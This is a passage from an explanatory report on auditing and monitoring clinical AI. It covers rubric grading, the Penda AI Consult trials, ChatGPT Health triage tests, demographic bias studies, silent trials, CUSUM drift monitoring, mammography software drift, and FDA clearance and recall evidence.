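A rubric is a list of things an answer should or should not contain, each worth points. Clinicians write it before they see any answers. Suppose a parent writes that a toddler has swallowed a button battery. The rubric might give 10 points for sending the family to an emergency department at once and 4 for advising against making the child vomit. It might subtract 8 for suggesting that they wait for symptoms. A grader marks each item as met or not met, adds up the points for the items met, and divides by the 14 points available. An answer that earns both rewards but also suggests waiting scores 6/14, or 43%.

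In HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of test conversations about health, the language model GPT-4.1 grades answers against rubrics written by physicians. Like average accuracy, an average rubric score doesn't show which failures are dangerous. Two models can have the same score when one loses points for long-winded answers and the other for telling parents to wait when waiting is dangerous. An auditor should report failures on the dangerous items separately.

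Other studies ask graders to place a whole answer or medical record on a scale, often from 1 to 5. Researchers usually measure agreement between graders with kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of cases on which the graders agree and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.50 for the urgency of the psychiatric cases, but only 0.22 when pairs of physicians judged whether a Penda visit contained a treatment error. The physicians found errors in about half of the visits, so they would agree about 50% of the time by chance. A kappa of 0.22 therefore means they agreed about 61% of the time.

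Reading thousands of answers takes a lot of work, so a second language model often does it. The auditor has to check its grading by having people grade a sample without seeing its verdicts. Weilnhammer and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to sort free-text advice into urgency levels, and two members of the team sorted 240 of the same answers. The model agreed with them 82% of the time, and they agreed with each other 83% of the time, so here it was about as good as another person. It also gave almost identical verdicts when it graded everything three times (a kappa of 0.99), but that is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since a grader can make the same mistake every time.

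### Checking visit notes

An auditor has to check a drafted note against a recording or transcript of the visit for both invented facts and omissions. To find invented facts, the auditor checks whether the transcript supports each statement in the note. To find omissions, the auditor uses the transcript to list what the next doctor would need to know, then looks for each item in the note. Someone then rates how much harm each error could do, because a missing allergy matters more than a misspelt street name.

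The strictness of the grading instructions can affect scores more than differences between products do, as it did when Fox and colleagues compared three commercial scribes. An auditor should set the wording of these instructions in advance and use it for every product and version.

Evaluations in routine use seldom go this far. In the randomised trial of DAX Copilot and Nabla, physicians only reported how often they noticed inaccuracies. In a later trial of AI Consult at Penda, experts rated 2,000 visit records (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). AI Consult does not write notes from a recording, but clinicians can copy its suggestions into their own notes. Records from clinicians with the tool had 68% higher odds of a better completeness rating. Agweyu and colleagues also cite a small Japanese trial in which notes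 drafted by a language model and edited by clinicians were better than notes written by clinicians alone.

These ratings mostly measure how good a note looks. Without a recording, a grader can't tell whether an examination described in the note took place, and Fox and colleagues found invented examinations in notes of telephone calls.

### Advising clinicians: the Penda studies

Penda's patients mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship and work largely without specialists nearby. One of them, Vyonne Njeri, described a typical case in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026). Njeri thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but the AI tool showed a yellow signal for his fast heart rate. Njeri then listened to his heart and heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect.

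To measure how often the tool helps, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared 20,589 visits to clinicians with the tool and 18,990 visits to clinicians without it. (The paper's abstract gives the total as 39,849, but the two groups add up to 39,579.) A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, rated a random sample of 5,666 visit records without knowing which clinicians had the tool. GPT-4.1 and another OpenAI model, o3, also graded the records. The table shows how much less common each kind of error was with AI Consult.

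| Kind of error | Physicians | GPT-4.1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% | 47% | 46% |
| Choice of tests | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Diagnosis | 16% | 19% | 16% |
| Treatment | 13% | 22% | 19% |

The physicians often disagreed with each other, but they did not know which clinicians had the tool, so their disagreements are more likely to have hidden a benefit than created one. A bigger problem is that they graded the written record of each visit, not the visit itself. AI Consult prompts clinicians to fill gaps in their notes, so some visits may have received better grades without better care. That would fit the large effect on history-taking. The AI graders found larger effects than the physicians did for treatment and history. OpenAI made both these graders and GPT-4o, so they may apply similar standards for a good note. OpenAI also funded the study and employed several of its authors.

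The later trial measured patient outcomes. From April to July 2025, Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics and randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, now running the May 2025 release of GPT-4o. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, receiving unplanned emergency care and suffering harm such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants telephoned the patients, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged the reported events without knowing which clinical officers had used the tool.

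Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures", which readers could easily take to mean that treatment failed in fewer patients with the tool, although the raw count was slightly higher. The adjustment can reverse the direction because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 585 patients saw clinicians without the tool and 90 saw clinicians with it, while at another, 401 saw clinicians without it and 1,088 saw clinicians with it.

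The trial could reliably detect only a halving of treatment failures. Bilal Mateen, one of its authors, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

The two results can be reconciled. The figures from Korom and colleagues imply that physicians grading the records found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Only about 2% of patients in the trial, however, had a treatment failure. Most of the errors that graders mark evidently do no harm that shows within two weeks, perhaps because most coughs and fevers get better anyway. Removing an eighth of them may therefore change little for patients. The trial shows that a fall in graded errors is weak evidence of better health, though it doesn't prove that the tool is useless.

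The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Neither study repeated the comparison with a newer model, and Agweyu and colleagues call their results a "temporal benchmark" because later versions may perform differently.

### Advising patients: the ChatGPT Health test

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it from 9 to 11 January and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). Their log lists the underlying model as gpt-5-mini thinking. They wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with test results and one without, and varied the patient's race, gender and two other details to produce 960 messages. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to determine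 the correct urgency of each case. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now), so nobody had to interpret its answers.

The system was accurate in 93% of cases that could wait weeks, but in 35% of those that needed no doctor and 48% of emergencies. In the other 52% of emergencies, it told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), an announcement from the researchers' institution, warned of failures "in a significant number of serious cases".

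The 52% miss rate comes from only two scenarios. In one, a patient with asthma has been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency in 28 of 32 responses. In the other, a patient with diabetes is developing ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and ChatGPT Health underrated the urgency in 5 of 32. After peer reviewers pointed out the small number of emergencies, the researchers added stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 of those responses right. Across all six emergencies, the miss rate is 17%, and 28 of the 33 misses come from the asthma scenario.

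The researchers also checked whether a message offering crisis support appeared when users described suicidal thoughts. It appeared in 41 of 224 conversations, with no sensible pattern. In one scenario, where the user had identified a method, the message appeared all 16 times, but it stopped appearing entirely when the researchers added normal details such as laboratory values and vital signs.

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues reran the 60 basic cases on six newer models from three companies: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They couldn't retest ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region. They varied the wording of the question and the form of the answer, and counted how often the models underrated the urgency of the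 asthma and ketoacidosis cases.

| | Answer as a letter | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 17% | 35% |
| Wording closer to a patient's | 21% | 50% |

The same models look three times as dangerous in one format as in another. Much of this difference comes from converting free-text answers into lettered urgency categories. A typical free-text answer to the ketoacidosis case told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient had no way to take them. The two AI graders, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often scored such answers as "within 24 to 48 hours". They disagreed on 11.5% of the patient-style free-text answers. A physician who reviewed a sample considered this advice safe and doubted that the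 asthma patient, who could still speak in full sentences, had to go to an emergency department.

That doubt is less convincing for the version with test results. The patient's blood oxygen is low, carbon dioxide is raised and airflow is well below normal, which the original researchers took as signs of approaching respiratory failure. When they had to answer with a letter, all six newer models recommended the emergency department every time. ChatGPT Health had failed to do so in 13 of 16 responses. So the format explains much of the headline figure, but ChatGPT Health did have a weakness with this case in January.

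In the psychiatric study, the 15 chatbots had the opposite tendency, with 97% of their errors overstating the urgency. They understated it in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%). They were least accurate on cases that needed a doctor within a week, rating only 20% correctly. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to overstate the urgency of other cases more, the same trade-off as in choosing a threshold. Three of the study's authors work for Microsoft, which sells a competing health assistant, but the study did not test any Microsoft product.

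### Changing only the patient's demographics

To test for bias, an auditor changes the description of the patient in a case while keeping every clinical fact the same. Any consistent difference in the model's advice must then come from the description. This test often needs no human grader, because the versions are compared with each other, but it can't show which version got the better advice.

The largest example is a 2025 study by Omar and colleagues, summarised in *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. They gave nine commercial and open-source models 1,000 emergency department cases, each with 32 descriptions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often for patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+, and for some of these patients they recommended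 mental health assessments six to seven times as often. They recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes. All nine models had these tendencies, but none is newer than 2025.

Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or gender in ChatGPT Health. In the more serious cases, it underestimated the urgency for 17.0% of Black patients and 14.3% of patients whose race was not mentioned. But the confidence interval for race runs from half the odds of an error to more than seven times the odds, so the study could have missed a large bias. It also did not vary income, housing or sexual orientation, where Omar and colleagues found some of the biggest differences. The two studies are therefore compatible, and the ChatGPT Health results are not evidence that newer models no longer have the bias.

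The method works for other details too. In cases where two adjacent urgency levels were acceptable, ChatGPT Health departed from its usual answer in 13% of responses when the case included an anchoring statement, such as false reassurance, and in 3% when it didn't. For a chatbot that patients consult alone, this may matter more than the demographic results, because people often play down their symptoms and no clinician is there to notice.

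An auditor should not assume that different language models have the same biases. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* reports that biases varied with the model and the task in tests of three Chinese models. Qwen, for example, recommended hospital transfers more often for uninsured patients and estimated lower needs for pain medication in women.

### Are test cases too unlike real patients?

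In the published peer reviews of the ChatGPT Health study, one reviewer raised the usual objection to such tests, that real users write long, muddled messages and are more likely to call an ambulance than open a chatbot in a true emergency. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some people will ask a chatbot anyway because it is free and always available, and that rare mistakes can still harm many people when millions use it.

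The reply is convincing when the aim is to find failures. If one conversation in a thousand concerned an emergency, an auditor would have to read 100,000 of them to find 100 emergencies, and some of those patients would already have come to harm. Hospital records contain many real emergencies, but clinicians wrote them after questioning and examining the patient, so they are no closer than cases written for the audit to what a frightened person would type. Cases written for the audit also let the auditor change one detail at a time.

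These audits can't show how often a chatbot fails its actual users. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that their miss rate is probably a lower limit, because real patients' messages are less complete. But real patients can also answer questions, and the test didn't allow the chatbot to ask any. In the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected, 37% asked the patient something and 60% made the advice depend on information the model lacked. Nobody replied, so the graders scored the model's first response as if it were its final advice.

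Simulated conversations are meant to close this gap. The auditor writes a full description of an invented patient, including facts to reveal only when asked. A second language model plays the patient, the conversation runs until the chatbot gives its advice, and a grader scores the whole exchange against a rubric. The simulated patient can spoil the test by volunteering too much or making up symptoms, so someone has to check what it says too. Fraile Navarro and colleagues prefer to write the patient's answers in advance, which makes the test repeatable, but the chatbot may ask something the script doesn't cover. They call a test of this kind the most important missing experiment in the field, but neither they nor Weilnhammer and colleagues ran one.

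### What one version's audit says about the next

Weilnhammer and colleagues tested an older and a newer model from each of four companies. The table shows the change from the older model to the newer one in percentage points.

| Models | Overall accuracy | Emergencies recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.6 | −5.4 | +7.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro | +25.0 | −3.6 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 | −2.7 | 0.0 |
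| Grok-3 and Grok-4 | +6.8 | +4.2 |

Gemini's overall accuracy rose by 25 points while it recognised slightly fewer emergencies, so a deployer can't assume that a more accurate version is better at recognising emergencies. The changes for emergencies are also too small to mean much, because each model was tested on at most 28 of them and 3.6 points is one case. An auditor would need a separate set of about 435 emergencies for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in missed emergencies from 5% to 10%, or somewhat fewer if both versions were tested on the same ones.

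Penda's experience shows the risk of relying on an early check. Its staff reviewed 100 answers from the first version of AI Consult. They could not judge one because the visit had too little documentation, and they found none of the other 99 unsafe, which is compatible with a true rate of unsafe answers of up to about 3%. Different reviewers later found 4% of the second version's red alerts unsafe or inappropriate. Penda could also replace GPT-4o with another model without rebuilding the tool, and the trial would then provide little evidence about the changed tool.

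The error rates from an audit therefore apply only to the model version tested, but the deployer can reuse the cases, rubrics and grading instructions to test a new model before switching, starting with the failures found in the old one. Some of the cases should stay private. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their messages and the correct answers, which let others repeat the test. But the published material may be in a later model's training data, and a perfect score on the asthma patient would then prove very little.

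## Silent trials, monitoring and updates

Tests on stored cases use data that someone has sorted. Live data can differ in unexpected ways, so a careful hospital first runs a new system on current patients without showing staff the output. Monitoring follows this silent trial and has to continue for as long as the system is in use, because patients, equipment and the software all change.

### Running the system unseen

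At the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto, researchers built a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and estimates whether a blockage will need surgery. In the first tests its AUC was 0.90. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a later test on new patients, from August to December 2020, in which a separate team recorded the model's predictions and the treating doctors never saw them. The AUC was 0.50, and the model flagged every kidney as blocked.

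The researchers suspected that the new patients were too different, since they were younger on average. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The main cause turned out to be the file format. The training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC rose to 0.84. They then retrained the model on both sets of images and ran a second silent trial, in which the AUC was 0.92. (That figure is less certain than it looks, because the 75 blocked kidneys in the second trial came from only 28 children.)

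The log of a silent trial should contain the time, the software version, the inputs as they arrived, the output, and any failure to produce one. Evaluators later add what happened to the patient and what the doctors decided. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a model at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London that predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions. The software stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, and each could be checked against the actual length of stay once the child went home.

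How long the trial has to run depends mostly on how rare the condition is:

$$\text{weeks needed} = \frac{\text{cases needed}}{\text{patients per week} \times \text{share with the condition}}$$

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial of Google's mammogram reader at two London screening services. The smaller service contributed about 465 women a week, and screening found cancer in 0.71% of its women. It would need 30 weeks to collect 100 cancers, the lower end of the usual rule of thumb. Another mammogram reader, Mia, ran silently in Birmingham for eight months. In that time, human readers called back 78 women who had cancer, according to *Meeting Abstracts from the British Society of Breast Radiology* (2024).

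Gross faults show up much sooner. If a model flags every kidney, the hospital will notice within days, and Kelly and colleagues saw after about two weeks that their threshold was wrong. A hospital can therefore fix such faults early, but it shouldn't take two weeks without obvious problems as evidence that the system rarely misses disease.

Nobody acts on the output of a silent trial, so it can't show whether staff will trust the alerts, whether false alarms will wear them out, or whether patients will do better. Many trials also don't establish accuracy properly. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 trials published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUC or similar measures, but far fewer described checking the outputs against what was clinically true in that hospital. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials.

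### What to watch after launch

Monitoring starts with a list of measures, a normal range for each, and a named person who investigates when a measure leaves its range.

| What to track | Example | What a change might mean |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Scanner model, missing laboratory results | New equipment or record forms |
| Outputs | Share of patients flagged each week | Different patients, or a threshold that no longer fits |
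| Accuracy | Sensitivity and PPV in cases with a label | The model has become less accurate, or the labels have changed |
| Staff responses | Share of outputs accepted, corrected or ignored | Too much trust, or too little |

The Mayo Clinic in the United States runs 17 radiology programs that it built itself, mostly for outlining organs or processing images. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first went into use in 2019, but that monitoring began in earnest only in spring 2024. Monitoring soon revealed that the weekly number of runs had fallen to zero for two programs. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to a type of MRI scan, so the scans no longer reached the software. In the other, a change to the hospital's computer systems had cut the program off, and the team retired it because an alternative was already running.

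A third chart showed an unexpected peak in the number of results that radiologists had accepted or rejected. A new user had been responding to the wrong program's results, which matters because accepted results can enter the patient's record. None of these three problems was a model error, and a chart of accuracy would not have shown any of them.

Mayo is unusually well equipped for this work. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice.

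### Choosing when to raise the alarm

Every measure varies by chance, so a hospital needs a rule for deciding which changes to investigate. Suppose a screening service examines 900 women a week and its software normally flags 10% of them. Chance alone gives this weekly figure a standard deviation of one percentage point. A simple control chart raises an alarm when a single week is more than three standard deviations from normal, here below 7% or above 13%. A jump to 30% would set it off in the first week, but a rise to 11% would take 44 weeks on average to set it off.

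A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart notices small changes sooner because it adds up the evidence from successive weeks. If *x* is the percentage flagged in week *t*, the running total *C* is

$$C_t = \max(0,\ C_{t-1} + x_t - 10.5)$$

The 10.5 is halfway between the normal rate and the 11% the service wants to detect. Ordinary weeks lower the total towards zero, and weeks with a high rate raise it.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
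|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (%) | 10.2 | 11.3 | 10.9 | 11.6 | 11.1 | 12.0 |
| Running total | 0 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

With an alarm limit of 4, the chart raises an alarm in week 6, although no single week came near 13%. A limit of 2 would have raised the alarm in week 4 but would also produce many more false alarms.

| Alarm limit | Average time between false alarms | Average delay in noticing a rise to 11% |
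|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 3 | 2.3 years | 6 weeks |
| 4 | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |
| 5 | 18 years | 10 weeks |

A limit of 4 seems easier to choose for one chart than for a whole department, because false alarms add up across charts. A department with 17 programs and four charts for each has 68 charts, and at that limit it would get a false alarm about every five weeks. At a limit of 2, it would get nearly two a week, and staff would soon stop investigating them.

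The calculation also assumes that the service knows its normal rate and usual variation. Roy and colleagues used CUSUM charts to track gaps between patient groups in simulated data. False alarms and missed changes depended far more on which simulated patients they had drawn than on the disease, and an alarm limit tuned on one set of patients didn't work for the next.

Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested a monitoring platform that needs no reference labels. They ran two commercial chest X-ray programs on stored images at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts in Britain. For each finding, such as fluid in the lungs, they used a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, adjusted for age and sex, to detect a doubling or halving of the odds that the software would report it. The charts detected few changes. The researchers could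 report the charts for only one trust, because the platform deleted its raw data after 30 days and they had collected the other trust's data too late.

They also tracked how often radiographers and radiologists in training accepted the software's findings over ten sessions. Agreement stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, which the researchers interpret as a sign of automation bias, the habit of accepting what a machine suggests. That is possible, but each trust had only four readers, and without reference labels nobody can tell whether they had become careless or had learned when the software was right. (Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.)

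Radiotherapy departments have a similar difficulty. Staff correct the organ outlines that software draws, and the size of the corrections is a convenient measure of the software's accuracy. In *Statistical process control for performance monitoring and continuous quality assurance*, staff corrected the outlines slightly less in routine use than in the initial tests. The difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers thought staff had probably taken extra care during the tests.

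### Why live accuracy is hard to measure

The most direct check on a system is to keep measuring its sensitivity and PPV, but the labels may arrive too late to be useful. In British breast screening, women return every three years, so a cancer that the software missed may not be found until the next screening. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning. For a model that predicts 30-day survival, a hospital could check the AUC for five-day survival. Some labels never arrive. For example, a woman who isn't called back has no biopsy, so a slow-growing cancer may stay unrecorded.

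A harder problem is that a good alert counts as a false alarm when it leads to treatment that prevents the predicted event. Ansari and colleagues described this effect in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and Ansari, Baur and Admon returned to it in a longer paper, *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (2026).

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate unless someone intervenes. The software flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100.

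| | Nobody acts on the alerts | Treatment prevents half of the flagged cases | Treatment prevents 90% of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 8 of 200 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 | 20 of 800 |
| Measured sensitivity | 80% | 67% | 29% |
| Measured PPV | 40% | 20% | 4% |

The software is the same in all three columns, but its measured sensitivity is lowest where it does the most good. A hospital that had to switch it off below 70% sensitivity would do so because the software was working.

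Ansari and colleagues showed the effect on a published model by altering its patients' records. They marked some flagged patients as treated and removed some of the bad outcomes that followed. The AUC fell sharply as treatment became more frequent and more effective, though the model's predictions had not changed. In a second simulation, a 16-percentage-point rise in the share of patients treated threw off the measured sensitivity by about 40% of its true value and the PPV by about 65%.

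They propose to correct the figures by estimating how many bad outcomes the alerts prevented. For PPV, the correction amounts to

$$\text{true PPV} = \text{measured PPV} + \frac{\text{share of all patients saved by the alerts}}{\text{share of all patients flagged}}$$

In the middle column, the alerts saved 40 patients in 1,000 and the software flagged 200, so the true PPV is 0.20 + 0.04/0.20, or 40%. A hospital can't observe the 40 directly, so it has to estimate the number from the effect of the treatment. That requires records of everything that influenced both who received the treatment and how they fared. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit eCARTv5 or Epic's sepsis alert, which score each patient many times.

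The percentage of unflagged patients who deteriorate needs no correction if the software influences care only through its alerts, because these patients are treated as they would have been without it. In the example, this percentage is 2.5% in every column. A hospital can track it with little effort, although it will also rise if patients in general become sicker.

Other solutions have drawbacks. Withholding the output from a random group of patients gives clean labels, but is hard to defend once staff consider the alert part of normal care. Feng and colleagues (2022) warn in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* that checking accuracy only in untreated patients can raise the number of false alarms. The mix of untreated patients shifts as doctors change how they respond to the software. A silent trial avoids these problems, and may be a hospital's last chance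 to measure accuracy before the software affects the labels.

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) points out that the distortion can also make a harmful model look better. For example, a model might flag 100 patients as unlikely to survive, of whom 60 would die even with full treatment. If doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction and 90 die, the model's PPV rises from 60% to 90%, and a monitoring chart would show an improvement despite the 30 additional deaths.

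### A software upgrade on the mammography machines

The clearest published example of drift comes from breast screening in north-east Scotland. For *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues ran Mia, the program later tried in Birmingham, on the stored mammograms of 55,916 women screened from 2016 to 2019. The images came from five X-ray machines of the same make and model. Mia's developer, Kheiron, had trained and tested the program on images from several manufacturers' machines, including an older model by the same manufacturer.

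The AUC was 0.95, but at the threshold Kheiron had set in advance, Mia flagged 47.7% of the women for further tests, while the screening service had called back 5.0%. The researchers gave Kheiron 16,204 of the examinations so that it could set a new threshold for the site.

The new threshold exposed a second problem. The share of women Mia flagged jumped suddenly on four of the five machines, on a different date for each. The cause, found in the image files, was an upgrade of the machines' own software from version 1.7 to 1.8, which altered the images. Mia flagged 8.3% to 13.2% of women a month before the upgrade and 23.8% to 38.6% afterwards. Mia itself hadn't changed, and the upgrade did not make the human readers less accurate.

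Kheiron then set separate thresholds for the two versions. The table gives results for the 45,444 examinations that Kheiron had not used to set those thresholds.

| | Women flagged | Cancers flagged, of 303 found by screening | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mia, original threshold | 48.3% | 298 | 52.1% |
| Mia, separate thresholds | 13.0% | 277 | 87.6% |
| First human reader | 5.4% | 261 | 95.2% |

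After recalibration, Mia flagged about 16,000 fewer women but missed 21 cancers that it would have caught at the original threshold. It still flagged more than twice as many women as the first reader, and more than the 9% that British standards allow for two readers together. It also flagged 47 of the 138 cancers that surfaced between screening rounds. Flagging 13% of women at random would have caught about 18 of them.

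No woman was affected, because the study used old images. In live use, a weekly chart of the share of cases flagged would have shown the jump almost at once. Setting the new threshold was harder, because there were so few cancers after the upgrade that the researchers had to send Kheiron images of 35 more. De Vries and colleagues doubt that many screening centres could gather enough data to set a threshold themselves, and suggest a national scheme.

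Google's program had a similar problem. On stored images, it flagged 10.9% of women examined on the machine model used in Scotland and 6.3% of those examined on the older one. In the London silent trial, it flagged 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. Kelly and colleagues had chosen the threshold using images from 2016, and the trial took place in 2023. After they raised the threshold, the program flagged 6.7% and 10.0%. They relied mainly on the share of women flagged because the trial included only 73 cancers, so nobody knows precisely how many cancers the new threshold would miss.

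In Switzerland, researchers compared one commercial program's results on three mammography devices, using 22,673 examinations (University of St. Gallen's *Neue Publikation in Insights into Imaging*). They also calculated a separate threshold for each device. But the examinations included 130 cancers across the three devices, so each threshold depends on a few dozen cancers.

### Controlling updates

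The Scottish upgrade came from the maker of the X-ray machines, and the AI program stayed the same. Changes to the AI are easier to control because somebody decides to make them. Before switching to a new version, a hospital can rerun its saved test cases and then run the new version silently beside the old. After the switch, it needs a way to return to the old version and new normal ranges for its monitoring charts. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied instead kept the old version, version 1 of Epic's sepsis alert, running silently after the switch.

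Retraining a system on recent records can do harm if the system has been working. In the middle column of the earlier example, staff had treated the flagged patients, so only 20% of them deteriorated. A model retrained on those records would underestimate the risk to such patients. It would then flag fewer of them, and some would go without the treatment that had protected them.

US rules used to fit such changes badly because a company generally needed a new review each time it substantially altered a device. A 2022 law lets the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the tests each must pass, how each will be released, and the risks. The company can then make those changes without another application, but anything outside the plan still needs one. For instance, a plan for an AI that reads mammograms could allow a new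 threshold after each upgrade to the X-ray machine's software, though someone would have to notice the upgrade first. With the new threshold, sensitivity would have to stay above 90% on at least 200 cancers.

### Adverse event reports and recalls

When monitoring fails, regulators depend on reports of harm. US manufacturers must tell the FDA about deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause them. Hospitals have narrower duties, and doctors and patients can report voluntarily.

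This system works better for a pump that stops than for software that misses a tumour. The doctor who reads the scan usually doesn't know that the software should have flagged something, and when the cancer appears two years later, few people will look up the old output. The threefold jump in Scotland would probably have produced no report either, because nothing broke and nobody was visibly hurt. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's reports on AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that the system is inadequate for judging the devices' safety.

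Reports that do arrive are also hard to interpret. In February 2026, a Reuters investigation described TruDi, a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received eight reports of malfunctions or injuries before the manufacturer added AI in 2021, and at least 100 afterwards. At least ten people were reportedly injured, including two who had strokes. The company that now sells TruDi says there is no credible evidence that the system or its AI caused any injury. The reports are unconfirmed and don't show how many operations used the system in each period, so they cannot settle the dispute. A rise this large is still a strong reason to investigate.

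Recalls are firmer evidence of a fault, because the company or the FDA has decided that something needs correcting. The remedy is often a software fix that leaves the product in use. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 AI devices, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. The other 890 devices may be sound, or nobody may have looked closely enough to find their faults.

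*Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* (Coleman and Pencina, 2025), published by the Paragon Health Institute, a US think tank, proposes retesting devices at set intervals, so that finding problems does not depend on someone noticing harm. Devices that prove stable would be retested less often. Testing would not give hospitals access to the manufacturer's code or give the manufacturer access to patients' data. Devices whose outputs are inherently unpredictable would also need continuous monitoring.

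## Who must test clinical AI, and what evidence they need

No general federal rule in the United States requires a hospital to check a clinical AI system's accuracy on its own patients. Developers bear most of the legal duty to test, and how much evidence they must provide depends on whether their software counts as a medical device. European law also places the duty mainly on developers, while Britain plans to spread it more widely.

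### Clearance by likeness to an earlier device

Most AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure. The developer names a device already on sale, known as the predicate, and argues that the new one is "substantially equivalent". The two must have the same intended use, and any technical differences must leave the new device at least as safe and effective. A device without a predicate can go through De Novo review, in which the developer has to show that the device itself is safe and effective. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 691 AI devices up to 2023, of which 668 used the 510(k) route and three had premarket approval.

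A 510(k) application often includes test results, but the developer doesn't have to run a prospective trial. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* covers 61 devices that went through the conventional procedure. Developers reported a retrospective analysis for 44 of them and a formal prospective trial for five, and did not report any clinical testing for the other 12.

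Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, warn that gaps in the evidence can pass down a chain of predicates. In an invented example, reviewers accept any product whose sensitivity is at most 3 percentage points below its predicate's. If the first product finds 92% of cases, the fifth could find only 80%, even though each passed its comparison. Abulibdeh and colleagues did not measure how often anything like this happens.

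### The evidence behind 1,357 devices

One study measured how much public evidence supports the AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. It searched the agency's summaries of all these devices for clinical trial registration numbers, then looked for results and publications. Only 34 devices (2.5%) had a linked trial. Twelve had posted results and twelve had a journal article. For three devices, the main outcome was one that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to carry out daily activities. Most of the other trials used accuracy as their main outcome.

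Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials, and 25 enrolled no more than 500 people.

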